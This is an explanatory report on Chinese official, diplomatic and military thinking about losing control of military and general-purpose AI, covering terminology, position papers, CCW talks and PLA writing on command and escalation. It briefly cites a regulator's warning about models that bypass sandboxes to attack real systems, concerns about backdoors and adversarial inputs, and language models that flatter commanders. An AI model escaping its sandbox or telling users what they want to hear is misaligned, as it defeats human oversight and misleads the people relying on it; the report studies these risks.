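# Chinese concern about losing control of military and general-purpose AI

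## Who speaks for China, and what they mean by loss of control

Chinese concern about losing control of artificial intelligence covers two kinds of technology. Military AI includes weapons that pick their own targets and software that helps officers make decisions. General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Ministries, military writers, regulators, scientists and nuclear specialists in China have all warned that people could lose control of one or the other. They often use the same words, so it is easy to miss that they fear different things and want different remedies.

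Two statements from 2026 show the overlap. On 11 March Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for the Ministry of National Defense, was asked about the American armed forces and said that people must keep all relevant weapon systems under their control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). On 17 July Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech about AI in the economy and in society that did not mention weapons. He asked governments to ensure that AI is "always under human control" and to keep refining "measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Full text*, the official English version of the speech (Xi, 2026).

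### Four things that can go out of control

It helps to pull apart four meanings. The sorting is the report's own; Chinese writers often run the meanings together.

1. A weapon acts outside its orders. An armed drone sent against a radar station attacks something else, and its operators cannot call it back.
2. Commanders cannot follow operations that run at machine speed. A headquarters approves strikes proposed by software faster than any officer there could check one of them.
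3. A crisis escalates beyond political leaders' control. Bad data lead one government to mistake an exercise for an attack, and its response starts a real war.
4. A general-purpose system escapes human direction. A model under test breaks out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which engineers try it out, and attacks a company's live servers.

*推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (Xie, 2026) is an article by a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. In a single line, Xie warns that skewed data may magnify strategic misjudgement and that autonomous systems out of control may cause a conflict to escalate. The Chinese word for "out of control" applies only to the machines in that line. Xie describes the crisis in terms of misjudgement and escalation, so anyone who searches Chinese texts for "loss of control" alone will miss much of the worry about war between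 states.

The problem of machine speed is harder to see because a person still signs the order. Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore, came close to describing it in May 2026. *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*, published by Global Times, reports that he described a more dangerous trend in the military use of AI and gave the growing role of large models in decisions about war as his example. Such decision-support systems analyse information or recommend actions and leave the formal decision to a person, who may have neither the time nor the information to overrule them.

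For general-purpose AI, the example in the list is close to one given by a Chinese official. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and AI regulator, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Regulators also use "loss of control" for more mundane problems. A policy that three Chinese agencies issued in May lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The policy requires developers to be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour.

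One Chinese use of "loss of control" falls outside the four. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a Chinese standards document of September 2025, also uses the term for losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The fear is that terrorists could learn about these weapons from a chatbot that is doing what they ask.

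The differences matter because each kind of loss of control needs a different remedy. In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks governments to work towards weapons that people can suspend at any time. The ability to suspend a weapon helps with a stray drone, but it does little for a commander who cannot tell which of a thousand recommendations to reject, and nothing for two governments misreading each other.

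### Shikong, kekong, anquan

*Shikong* (失控) combines the characters for "lose" and "control". Chinese speakers use it for a skidding car or a lost temper as readily as for a weapon. Readers have to tell from the rest of the sentence who has lost control of what.

Translators put *shikong* into English in different ways. In the defence ministry's bilingual text of March, which Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* reproduces, it is "technological runaway". MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026), an outside news service's summary of the same remarks, uses "loss of control", as does the official English version of Xi's July speech. A search for "loss of control" in official English would therefore find Xi's speech but miss the ministry's text, though both use the same Chinese word. Translations of the ministry's principle for military AI, *you ren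 zhudao* (由人主导), also differ. The phrase means that people should lead. The ministry's own translators chose the grander "human primacy", while MLex wrote "human-led".

*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable" and describes a property of a system, whereas *shikong* ("loss of control") describes an event. Officials often pair *kekong* with *anquan* in the set phrase *anquan kekong*, translated as "secure and controllable" in the English version of Xi's speech. Neither *kekong* nor *shikong* specifies who the controller is, which could be the user, the developer or the state. Sheehan and Singer infer that an AI that escapes human control has also escaped the Party's control.

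*Anquan* (安全) causes the most confusion, because it means both safety and security. English-speaking specialists usually use "AI safety" for preventing harm from a system's own faults and "AI security" for protecting against attackers and threats to the state. One paragraph of Xi's speech uses *anquan* for AI that people can trust and control, then for "national security", then for the security that one country should not place above another's. A Chinese call for more "AI *anquan*" may therefore mean better-behaved models, protection against American hackers, or both, and readers can tell which only from the context.

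The most telling mismatch between the Chinese and official English texts of the July speech concerns priorities. In the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*, Xi (2026) says that China has always given equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重). The English has China laying "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which drops the balance between the two goals and could lead a foreign reader to think that Beijing puts caution first. The same passage in Chinese promises AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, but the English omits "reliable" and has "safe, secure and controllable".

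None of this has to involve bad faith. The English versions are also official, and diplomats can be held to them. But Chinese officials work from the Chinese text, so that is the version to check when an argument depends on one word.

### How much each kind of text is worth

Xi Jinping's own words carry the most authority, and the defence ministry's slogans show how closely officials below him follow them. In March, ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin's motto was "people-centred, intelligence for good" (以人为本、智能向善), as quoted in Chinese in etnet's *劍指美國AI軍事化，中國國防部：反對利用AI損害他國主權和領土安全*. In July, Xi replaced the second half with *xiang shang xiang shan* (向上向善), roughly "for the positive and for good", and said he hoped AI would become a driver of shared prosperity and common security. On 24 September, when a reporter again asked Jiang about American military AI, he repeated Xi's motto and the "driver"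 phrase almost word for word and applied them to weapons, as quoted in Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026). New wording from a ministry may therefore reflect only Xi's latest speech, rather than a new policy.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues white papers that set out positions for the government as a whole. They are slow and general, so small changes in them are worth watching.

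Foreign ministry position papers address other governments. Diplomats word them with negotiations in mind, so they are the best guide to what China will defend in talks. But they are not treaties, and they give no orders to soldiers. Defence ministry spokespeople respond more quickly and state the official line with authority, but usually in only a few sentences, often in reply to a question about the United States. Their ministry does not command the People's Liberation Army (PLA) either, because the PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission.

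A document from a technical standards body is probably a better guide than a position paper to what Chinese companies will have to do, though it carries less authority as a statement of what China believes. Framework 2.0 is not binding, but the two organisations that released it work under the Cyberspace Administration, and Sheehan and Singer show how fast such a text can turn into rules. The first version came out in September 2024, and within four months the standards committee had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after the second version came out, the committee was recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard for grading risks.

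*PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, and its theory articles show what officers may argue in public, but they do not set doctrine. Xie's warning about runaway systems appeared there in September 2026. In October the newspaper published *把握军事智能化发展时与势* ("Grasp the Timing and Momentum of Military AI Development", 2026). It opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology, once armies use it, changes the way they fight almost by force and often against their commanders' will. Each article gives only part of the PLA's position.

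Newspaper editorials deserve even more caution. When the heads of American AI companies called in September for slower AI development, *China Daily* called it a "coordinated play" to keep the United States in front, and *Global Times* responded that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. The foreign ministry's spokesman spoke only in general terms against fearmongering and confrontation, CNA reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The editorials went well beyond the ministry's remarks and used *shikong* to argue for including China, which is different from planning to prevent loss of control.

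Journal articles by officers and academics are the least official of these texts, but they are often the most informative because they discuss missile guidance, early warning and software for nuclear commanders, while the official papers discuss control in general terms. Su and Yuan (2023) collected a body of these articles in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. An article about what AI could do for a missile is not evidence that anyone has built it. Some of the articles also relay foreign research. For example, two PLA analysts whom Su and Yuan quote were following a 2019 article by James Johnson in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*.

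The last group of sources is Track 2 papers, which come from talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes from one such channel, between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The two institutions have held 14 dialogues on AI since October 2019. Each side has published three reports on AI terms alone, which suggests how much effort the vocabulary takes. In Track 2 papers, experts can propose ideas that officials cannot yet voice, without committing anyone to them.

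### Treaty bodies and military terms

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a text. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work and has drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action. There is no agreed legal definition of these systems, and much of the dispute is about how to define them.

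*Intelligentised warfare* is the PLA's term for warfare in which AI shapes sensing, decision and action. Su and Yuan found the Chinese adjective, *zhinenghua* (智能化), in the 2015 defence white paper, where the English version translated it only as "smart"; the full phrase appeared in the 2019 white paper. PLA writing places intelligentisation after mechanisation (engines and armour) and informatisation (digital networks). A defence ministry spokesperson has named faster progress on all three together as a benchmark for the PLA's centenary in 2027. The armed forces are therefore supposed to keep AI under human control while also under instruction to adopt it quickly.

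Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. It matters especially to China, whose declared policy of no first use is a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. China's Ministry of National Defense repeated the policy in February 2026 and added that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum that its security requires (*国防部:美方是国际核秩序和全球战略稳定最大乱源*, 2026). A country with that policy depends on enough of its missiles surviving an attack. If AI helps an opponent find them, the danger comes from the opponent's AI working well, and human control over China's own AI would not remove it.

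### What is in dispute

Chinese officials say they oppose lethal weapons without human control, but it is unclear which autonomous weapons China would ban. In a 2022 working paper that Su and Yuan cite, China classed highly autonomous systems as acceptable if they always remain under human control, which could exempt a great many weapons from a ban. Meng backed a legally binding instrument "when conditions are mature" but did not say when that would be.

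A second dispute concerns what China has accepted on AI and nuclear weapons. Accepting the general principle that people should control weapons is a weaker commitment than agreeing on who, or what, may take part in a decision to launch. Even that agreement would be weaker if other governments could not verify it.

The hardest question to settle is whether this concern restrains what China builds. Su and Yuan judged in 2023 that China was unlikely to propose any rule restricting the development of military AI, given how fast it was bringing AI into its forces. Writing about civilian AI in 2025, Sheehan and Singer thought Beijing still gave development more weight than risk, in both its statements and its actions, though they saw the technical detail of the new framework as a sign that this might be starting to change.

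## The foreign and defence ministries on human control of weapons

China's foreign and defence ministries want governments, and great powers above all, to show restraint in the military use of AI, to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to seek absolute military superiority. They do not ask anyone to keep AI out of the armed forces. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, told a United Nations meeting that the military use of AI had become an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), a summary of his speech. Since they expect armies to adopt AI anyway, the ministries see the danger in how armies do it.

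That last demand is partly a complaint about American power, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also connected it with control. In its 2021 position paper, the ministry mentioned the pursuit of absolute advantage in the same sentence as miscalculation between governments, lost trust and escalating conflicts, but did not explain how one leads to another. Presumably a government that fears a rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead will rush its own systems into service without testing them properly. Elsewhere in the paper, the ministry warns against the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences, which fits that reading.

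### Five texts compared

The 2021 paper is still the fullest statement of the position. Li Song, then the disarmament ambassador, presented it to a CCW review conference in Geneva on 13 December 2021. Xinhua (2021) reported that he called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is broader and mostly about civilian AI. China's State Council Information Office then gave military AI its own section in the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The two statements from 2026, an answer by defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin in March and Shen's speech in June, are much shorter.

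| Text | What people must control | Who must act | At what stage | Does it bind China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, position paper, December 2021 | "Relevant weapon systems" | Countries, with people bearing final responsibility | The whole life cycle, with suspension at any time | Exhorts: "countries need to" |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, AI initiative, October 2023 | AI in general; the military sentence asks only for prudence | Research bodies for control; all countries, especially major ones, for prudence | Research, development and application | Exhorts: "should" |
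| China's State Council Information Office, white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Human beings, otherwise unspecified | Unstated, though "unauthorized actions" suggests use | Mostly exhorts, with some claims about China's own conduct |
| Jiang's answer, March 2026, in PLA Daily | Military uses of AI; the English adds weapon systems | People, otherwise unspecified | Unstated; his examples come from decisions in war | Impersonal "must", plus a promise to work on governance |
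| Shen's speech, June 2026, in Fudan University | "All relevant weapon systems" | Unstated | "At all times" | Exhorts: "should" |

The 2021 paper gives engineers the most to work with. In it, the ministry asks governments to build human-machine interaction into the entire life cycle of a weapon, train operators and set up a mechanism for holding people accountable. Taking this seriously would affect weapon design, because nobody can suspend a weapon in flight unless its designers have given it a radio link and a function that stops it on command. But the ministry softened the requirements for both suspension and interaction. On suspension, it asks only that "efforts must be made". The interaction has to be "necessary", and governments may consider the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics when they decide what that means. They could reasonably give less human attention to a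 missile seconds from its target than to a drone that circles for hours, but they could also use this discretion to reduce supervision of any weapon simply because they find it inconvenient.

The 2023 Initiative covers military AI in a single sentence, in which the ministry asks all countries, especially major ones, to be "prudent and responsible" in researching, developing and applying it. The ministry discusses keeping AI under human control two paragraphs later, where it addresses "R&D entities" in general and does not mention armed forces. Citing the Initiative as a Chinese call for human control of weapons therefore combines two separate passages.

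China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs itself combined the two ideas in April 2025 in a submission to the United Nations, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). The submission cited both earlier texts and listed human control of weapons under a "people-centered approach". It also asked for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, with stricter or looser management for different categories of AI. Each country would write its own laws "based on their national conditions", which leaves each government to set the levels. The clause on weapons is slightly more direct in the Chinese original, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, which says states are to ensure that people control them (由人控制), but neither version makes clear which people.

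In its November 2025 white paper, the government gave a purpose for human control that the earlier texts lack, "to prevent unauthorized actions". The phrase could refer to a weapon acting outside its orders, which is the plainest kind of loss of control, or to an officer using a weapon without permission. The English text does not make clear which the government meant. The government also wrote that humans, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war.

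The white paper's section on military AI omits the requirements for suspension at any time and interaction across the life cycle, as do the 2025 submission, Jiang's answer and Fudan's summary of Shen's speech. China has not withdrawn these requirements, and the white paper cites the 2021 paper by name. But later officials have left out the requirements that an outsider could most easily test, while keeping the general phrase about human control in every version.

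Outside readers have paid more attention to the white paper's ambition. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, contrasts it with China's 2005 arms control white paper, which had separate sections on missiles and on an arms race in outer space. The 2025 edition has a chapter on emerging fields, and Jamestown sees in it an open wish to shape norms and rules. Tianjiao Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, also sees a move towards a more proactive role. He connects it with Beijing's growing worry about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technologies blur the line between older and newer kinds of warfare.

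### What prompted Jiang Bin's statement

According to Xinhua, Jiang was responding on 11 March 2026 to a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran.

The reports arose from a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*. The Pentagon had also confirmed that it had cleared Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's company, for classified work. Chinese state media covered the dispute on the day Jiang spoke. *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang,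 2026), in China Daily, reported experts' warnings that rushing to put AI into lethal weapons could set off a global arms race, and their call for clear red lines.

Jiang objected to applying AI to military purposes without restriction, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, letting it "excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms power over life and death. He said these uses erode ethical restraint and accountability and risk technology running out of control. He added that the world of the film *The Terminator* could one day come true.

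Jiang's phrase about war decisions is more interesting than the film reference that got the headlines, because it covers decision-support software as well as weapons. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran for the air strikes of February to April 2026. Because Maven does not fire weapons itself, a rule about controlling weapon systems might not apply to it at all, but Jiang's objection clearly could.

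His word "excessively" (过度) implies that some influence is acceptable, but he did not say how much. That limit would matter to the PLA as much as to the Americans.

The Chinese and English versions of his answer also differ on control of weapons, the point that foreigners are most likely to quote. In the bilingual text in PLA Daily, Jiang says in the English that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", but the Chinese contains only the broader principle of human primacy. Anyone who quotes the defence ministry on control of weapons is therefore relying on its translators. The foreign ministry had put the clause about weapons into Chinese in its 2025 submission, so China is not promising foreigners something that it hides at home.

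The American policy went ahead, and on 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceX, to put advanced AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). One stated purpose was to help soldiers make decisions, which Jiang had said could go too far.

### Whom the verbs bind

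The 2021 paper phrases nearly all its recommendations as things "countries need to" do, while China itself "calls for", "welcomes" and "opposes". The main clause on weapons states that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control", without naming anyone responsible. The exhortations cover China in principle. So does the phrase "especially major countries", because Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department has described China as a major AI power, in the official account translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. But exhortations to all countries do not establish that China does these things or has said it will.

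The government uses firmer language in the white paper, where it writes that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". It adds a large qualification to this commitment in the same sentence, saying that China will keep bringing AI into its forces in line with global military trends, its security requirements and the practical needs of defence. An armed force that keeps up with global trends moves faster whenever its rivals do, which is roughly what other people mean by an arms race. The Chinese reply would be that keeping up for the sake of defence differs from trying to get ahead. That is a fair distinction between motives, but it would be hard to see from outside because both look like adding more AI to more weapons.

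The same paragraph comes closest to describing safeguards within China. It says China "highlights the necessity" of a quality control system and a mechanism for responding to risks, "takes necessary measures" against proliferation, and strengthens teaching on military ethics and security. A government can highlight the need for a quality control system without having one. The other two statements describe present practice, but the government does not name a responsible body, a test that a weapon has to pass, or a case in which failing a test delayed a system.

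Li repeated the pledge against an arms race in 2026, at an international summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, and added that China would "maintain policy transparency". That is useful but easy to provide, since publishing a white paper satisfies it. On 16 September, at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, the defence minister, Dong Jun, called for risk assessment, shared experience and new rules, and said that major powers should take the lead in shouldering responsibility, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow*. He did not say what China's own forces would do in the remarks that CNA quoted.

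### Which weapons, and how much control

The ministries do not define "relevant weapon systems" or "human control" in any of these texts, and most of the practical disagreement is about what these two phrases mean.

"Relevant" (相关) could mean every weapon that uses AI, or only those that choose their own targets. It is unclear under either reading whether the phrase covers software such as Maven, which produces a list of targets for a person to approve. China has defined the autonomous weapons it would ban in the Geneva talks, but the five texts do not refer to that definition when they call for human control.

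Governments could agree on the phrase "human control" and still build weapons that involve people to very different degrees. Suppose a commander orders a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target, to search a valley for two hours and attack any radar it detects. On a strict view of human control, an operator has to confirm each strike. A looser view requires only that an operator can watch and call off the attack. On the loosest view, the commander has already exercised control by choosing the valley, the two hours and the type of target, and nobody needs to be in contact with the aircraft after launch.

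A requirement that humans be able to suspend a weapon at any time would at least exclude a munition that flies out of radio contact. But this requirement appears only in the 2021 paper, and only as something that governments should make efforts towards. Shen's phrase "at all times" specifies when control must exist but does not define control. One could argue that a commander's instructions remain in force at all times, even while the munition is out of reach.

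The phrase has become no more precise after five years of repetition. Leaving the terms open has some merit, because governments often agree on a principle first and negotiate its content later, and a definition written in 2021 might have aged badly. But the International Committee of the Red Cross has been more specific. It wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). People can dispute where these lines fall, but an engineer could at least begin to assess whether a given weapon crosses them.

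### A position aimed at Washington

In 2021 Li Song appealed to "countries, especially great powers", and opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. He did not name the United States. Shen spoke on 23 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, the main standing forum for arms control talks. In *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*, Shen (2026) accused "a certain country" of seeking absolute strategic advantage, cited its global missile defences and later criticised the United States by name. In his one short paragraph on military AI, he called for an international framework and for controlling risks, but did not mention human control of weapons.

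The same texts also contain complaints about trade. In the 2021 paper, the foreign ministry asks governments to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology and not to stretch the idea of national security too far. Shen's February speech shows that this refers to export controls, which he objected to as a tool for decoupling economies. A government that accepted all of China's proposals would be agreeing to human control of weapons and also siding with China in a dispute about access to technology.

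The principle may still be a good one even if it suits China, and it would bind China too. The important question is whether China would give anything up. It gives up little for now by renouncing absolute superiority, because it is behind. It could give up more by accepting human control, if the definition were strict enough to exclude a weapon that the PLA wants. Officials do not name such a weapon in any of the five texts, or say what China would do if the United States refused to reciprocate. Chinese and American leaders did reach understandings on AI and nuclear weapons in 2024 and 2026, but these cover a much narrower set of decisions.

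The United States has made China's case easier to present. It did not attend the first United Nations meeting on military AI, where Shen gave his June speech, and it declined to sign the declaration at A Coruña.

But China did not sign either. According to Geopolitechs, 85 countries took part in that summit and 35 signed. The same article relays an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, which is unusually frank but carries less weight than a ministry statement. Jin writes that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use" and feared rules that would lock in Western countries' lead. He adds that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it. He says the Americans have much the same motive and want to keep their own freedom to deploy. The complaint about vagueness is reasonable, and it applies equally to the phrase "relevant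 weapon systems".

### The Chinese reply

In the white paper's section on conventional arms, China's State Council Information Office supports stronger legal mechanisms that balance "the legitimate security needs of all countries and humanitarian concerns". It also insists that the United Nations should be central to writing the rules, that every country should be able to take part, and that standards made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace norms that everyone accepts.

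This argument is stronger than its critics usually admit. A ban that the main military powers reject would mostly bind countries that were never going to build the weapons. The A Coruña declaration, which neither China nor the United States signed, is a fair example. Smaller states also have reason to distrust rules that a few allies wrote before inviting everyone else to sign.

The phrase "legitimate security needs" is as open to interpretation as the others, and each government judges its own needs. Consensus also lets the most reluctant government block an agreement. At the June meeting, where Shen asked for a framework based on consensus, the proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Klare reports that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures and that participants reached no agreement on what to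 do. China can therefore support binding rules in principle, knowing that the procedure it prefers makes them unlikely. This position could be calculated, or it could simply follow from China's long-standing attachment to the United Nations. An outsider cannot tell which from the official texts.

Anews reports that on 21 November 2026 the CCW's Seventh Review Conference gave experts two years to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. This was less than many governments wanted. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted governments to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026. China did not block the two-year mandate, although the consensus rule would have allowed it to.

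## Military writers on autonomy and command

Chinese officers and defence engineers who write about AI mostly assume the PLA needs it to win a future war, but many also distrust today's AI. Diplomats present human control as a principle for all countries, while officers have a more practical reason to want it. If they cannot predict or stop a system, their orders no longer determine what their forces do, and an enemy can exploit that.

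Two PLA Daily articles from 2026 show both attitudes. *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升* ("Advancing a Leap in Intelligentised Command and Control", July) starts from the premise that command and control affects who wins, and that a more complex battlefield calls for an intelligentised version of it. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("A Closer Look at Uncertainty in Intelligentised Command", November) grants that AI has made the battlefield more transparent, but argues that it has hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it. Hidden uncertainty is arguably worse than visible gaps in information, because commanders may not realise they are guessing.

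Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese writers have no settled definition of "loss of control" for AI. It borrows a definition of control from a 2024 work on command technology. Under that definition, people must be able to assess a thing clearly and accurately and to correct its course. Most of the failures that worry military writers take away one of these abilities.

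### Surveys of the literature

Foreign researchers have surveyed this writing several times, and their results depend a good deal on what they chose to read. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced an early survey, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*. Bresnick (2024) used a larger sample in a later CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, by the Japanese army colonel Takagi (2025), covers a year of theory articles in PLA Daily.

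*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, an American research institute, reviewed journals and news. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) counted phrases in eight and a half years of *PLA Daily*.

| Study | Texts | Period | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 journal articles | 2016–2020 | Work by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics |
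| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 of them studied closely | 2020–2022 | Keyword search of a Chinese academic database; the 59 discuss obstacles to military AI |
| Takagi | About 370 newspaper articles | 2023 | Military theory articles in PLA Daily |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal, news and opinion articles | January 2024–July 2025 | 16 journals in which PLA researchers often publish, plus keyword searches of news |
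| Lim | More than 145,000 newspaper articles | January 2018–June 2026 | Keyword counts in PLA Daily, mostly within 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control |

The two CSET studies are now mainly useful as history, since nearly all the articles in them predate ChatGPT. In Bresnick's sample, researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory described Chinese military AI as still in its infancy. In newer work, writers still complain about scarce data and poorly trained users, but they also worry that language models can invent facts or flatter their users.

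None of these studies can show what officers privately believe. Bresnick warns that censorship may have removed some journal articles altogether, and Wang and colleagues could read only the abstracts of some papers.

### Bad data and enemy deception

China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so its engineers have little combat data of their own. Several of the writers Bresnick read explain that a model trained on data from exercises, which are smaller and less intense than combat, may behave differently in a war. Even records of real battles would be of limited help, because a model needs correct labels to learn from, and confusion and enemy deception make it hard to establish afterwards what a sensor had detected. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy also complained that units kept some data on paper and seldom digitised it.

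The data shortage is worst underwater and in complex air combat, according to the papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed. Proposed remedies include collecting more data, writing algorithms that learn from small samples, and adding simulated data. Simulation is limited because a simulated enemy fights the way its programmers expect. Lim counted nine PLA Daily articles in 2018 that linked AI to the quality or supply of data, 77 in 2025 and another 71 in the first half of 2026. Some warn that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets or have "high score, low ability", doing well in tests and badly elsewhere.

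An enemy can also feed false data to a model that works well. Suppose a recognition model identifies air defence radars by their signals, and the enemy leaves a cheap transmitter in a field. The model labels it a radar, the label goes onto a map that several headquarters share, and planning software assigns missiles to the target. By the time a commander looks at the map, the transmitter has the same symbol as every real radar. Both CSET and Bresnick found concern about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. In a 2024 article that Wang and colleagues cite, Zeng and Li warned that enemies could use fake signals, maps and videos in this way, so AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without clearing it. Other writers fear hidden backdoors in the software, or attacks on the computing centres and power stations that military AI needs.

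The PLA also practises deception. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force fired on the Red Force's artillery and watched plumes rise from the batteries it thought it had destroyed. It learned that it had fallen into a trap only when the controllers halted the exercise. Officers who train to deceive an opponent's systems have good reason to worry that their own could be deceived.

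### Recommendations that a commander cannot check

Even when a system has good data, its user may be unable to judge its output. Many current models are "black boxes" whose own designers cannot fully explain why a given input led to a given output. A staff officer's software might recommend striking a bridge before a fuel depot, without showing him whether the advice rests on a recent satellite image or on a decoy. If he accepts the advice anyway, the software has in effect made the decision, but if he checks everything by hand, he loses the speed for which the PLA bought the software. Bresnick found writers who called explainability one of the main bottlenecks in AI development, and others who feared that commanders would refuse to trust what they could not understand.

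In the newer articles, writers worry at least as much about commanders who trust the machine too much. Wang and colleagues describe warnings about "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the explanations his system offers and stops looking for others. Scholars in their sample also fear mistakes that no human would make, because users cannot easily imagine them and so do not look for them. In March 2025, Hu Jianxin warned in PLA Daily about AI hallucinations, which are fluent statements that a language model has made up.

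Sycophancy in AI models may be harder to notice than hallucination. A PLA Daily article on the problem, reported by the South China Morning Post, warned that models cater to their users' preferences even when the users are plainly wrong. For example, a commander who suspects that the enemy will attack from the north asks his system for an assessment, and it gives more weight to the reports that support him. He then takes its answer as independent confirmation. He remains formally in charge, but he has lost the disagreement that a competent human staff might have given him.

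Focus, a Ukrainian news outlet, describes a prototype "digital chief of staff" that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology built for battalion commanders. In a simulated amphibious landing, it reached decisions 43 percent faster than experienced officers and recalled important data with more than 90 percent accuracy under jamming. It also detected that the enemy's reserves were unaccounted for and recommended sending scouts to look for an ambush. The article gives no comparable figure for the quality of its decisions. The researchers admit that the system has no baseline for a new commander with no record of past decisions. Relying on a commander's past decisions may also lead the system to repeat his habits, though the article reports no test of that.

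Wang and colleagues found that researchers propose two kinds of remedy. Some want to train officers better, with standard courses and a library of example cases. Others want software to present its options differently according to the user's task and the uncertainty involved. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College adds that units need clear rules about who is accountable, since a model cannot take responsibility.

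### Escalation at machine speed

Unlike the failures described so far, which could all occur with a single system, others require two armed forces that each use fast software. For example, one side's system might detect jamming, classify it as the start of an attack and send drones forward. The other side's system might then detect the drones and prepare its missiles, and the first system might detect the missiles and recommend striking them. Each system may be following its rules correctly. But the staffs need minutes to read a report and telephone a superior, so they would learn of the first step when the third was already under way.

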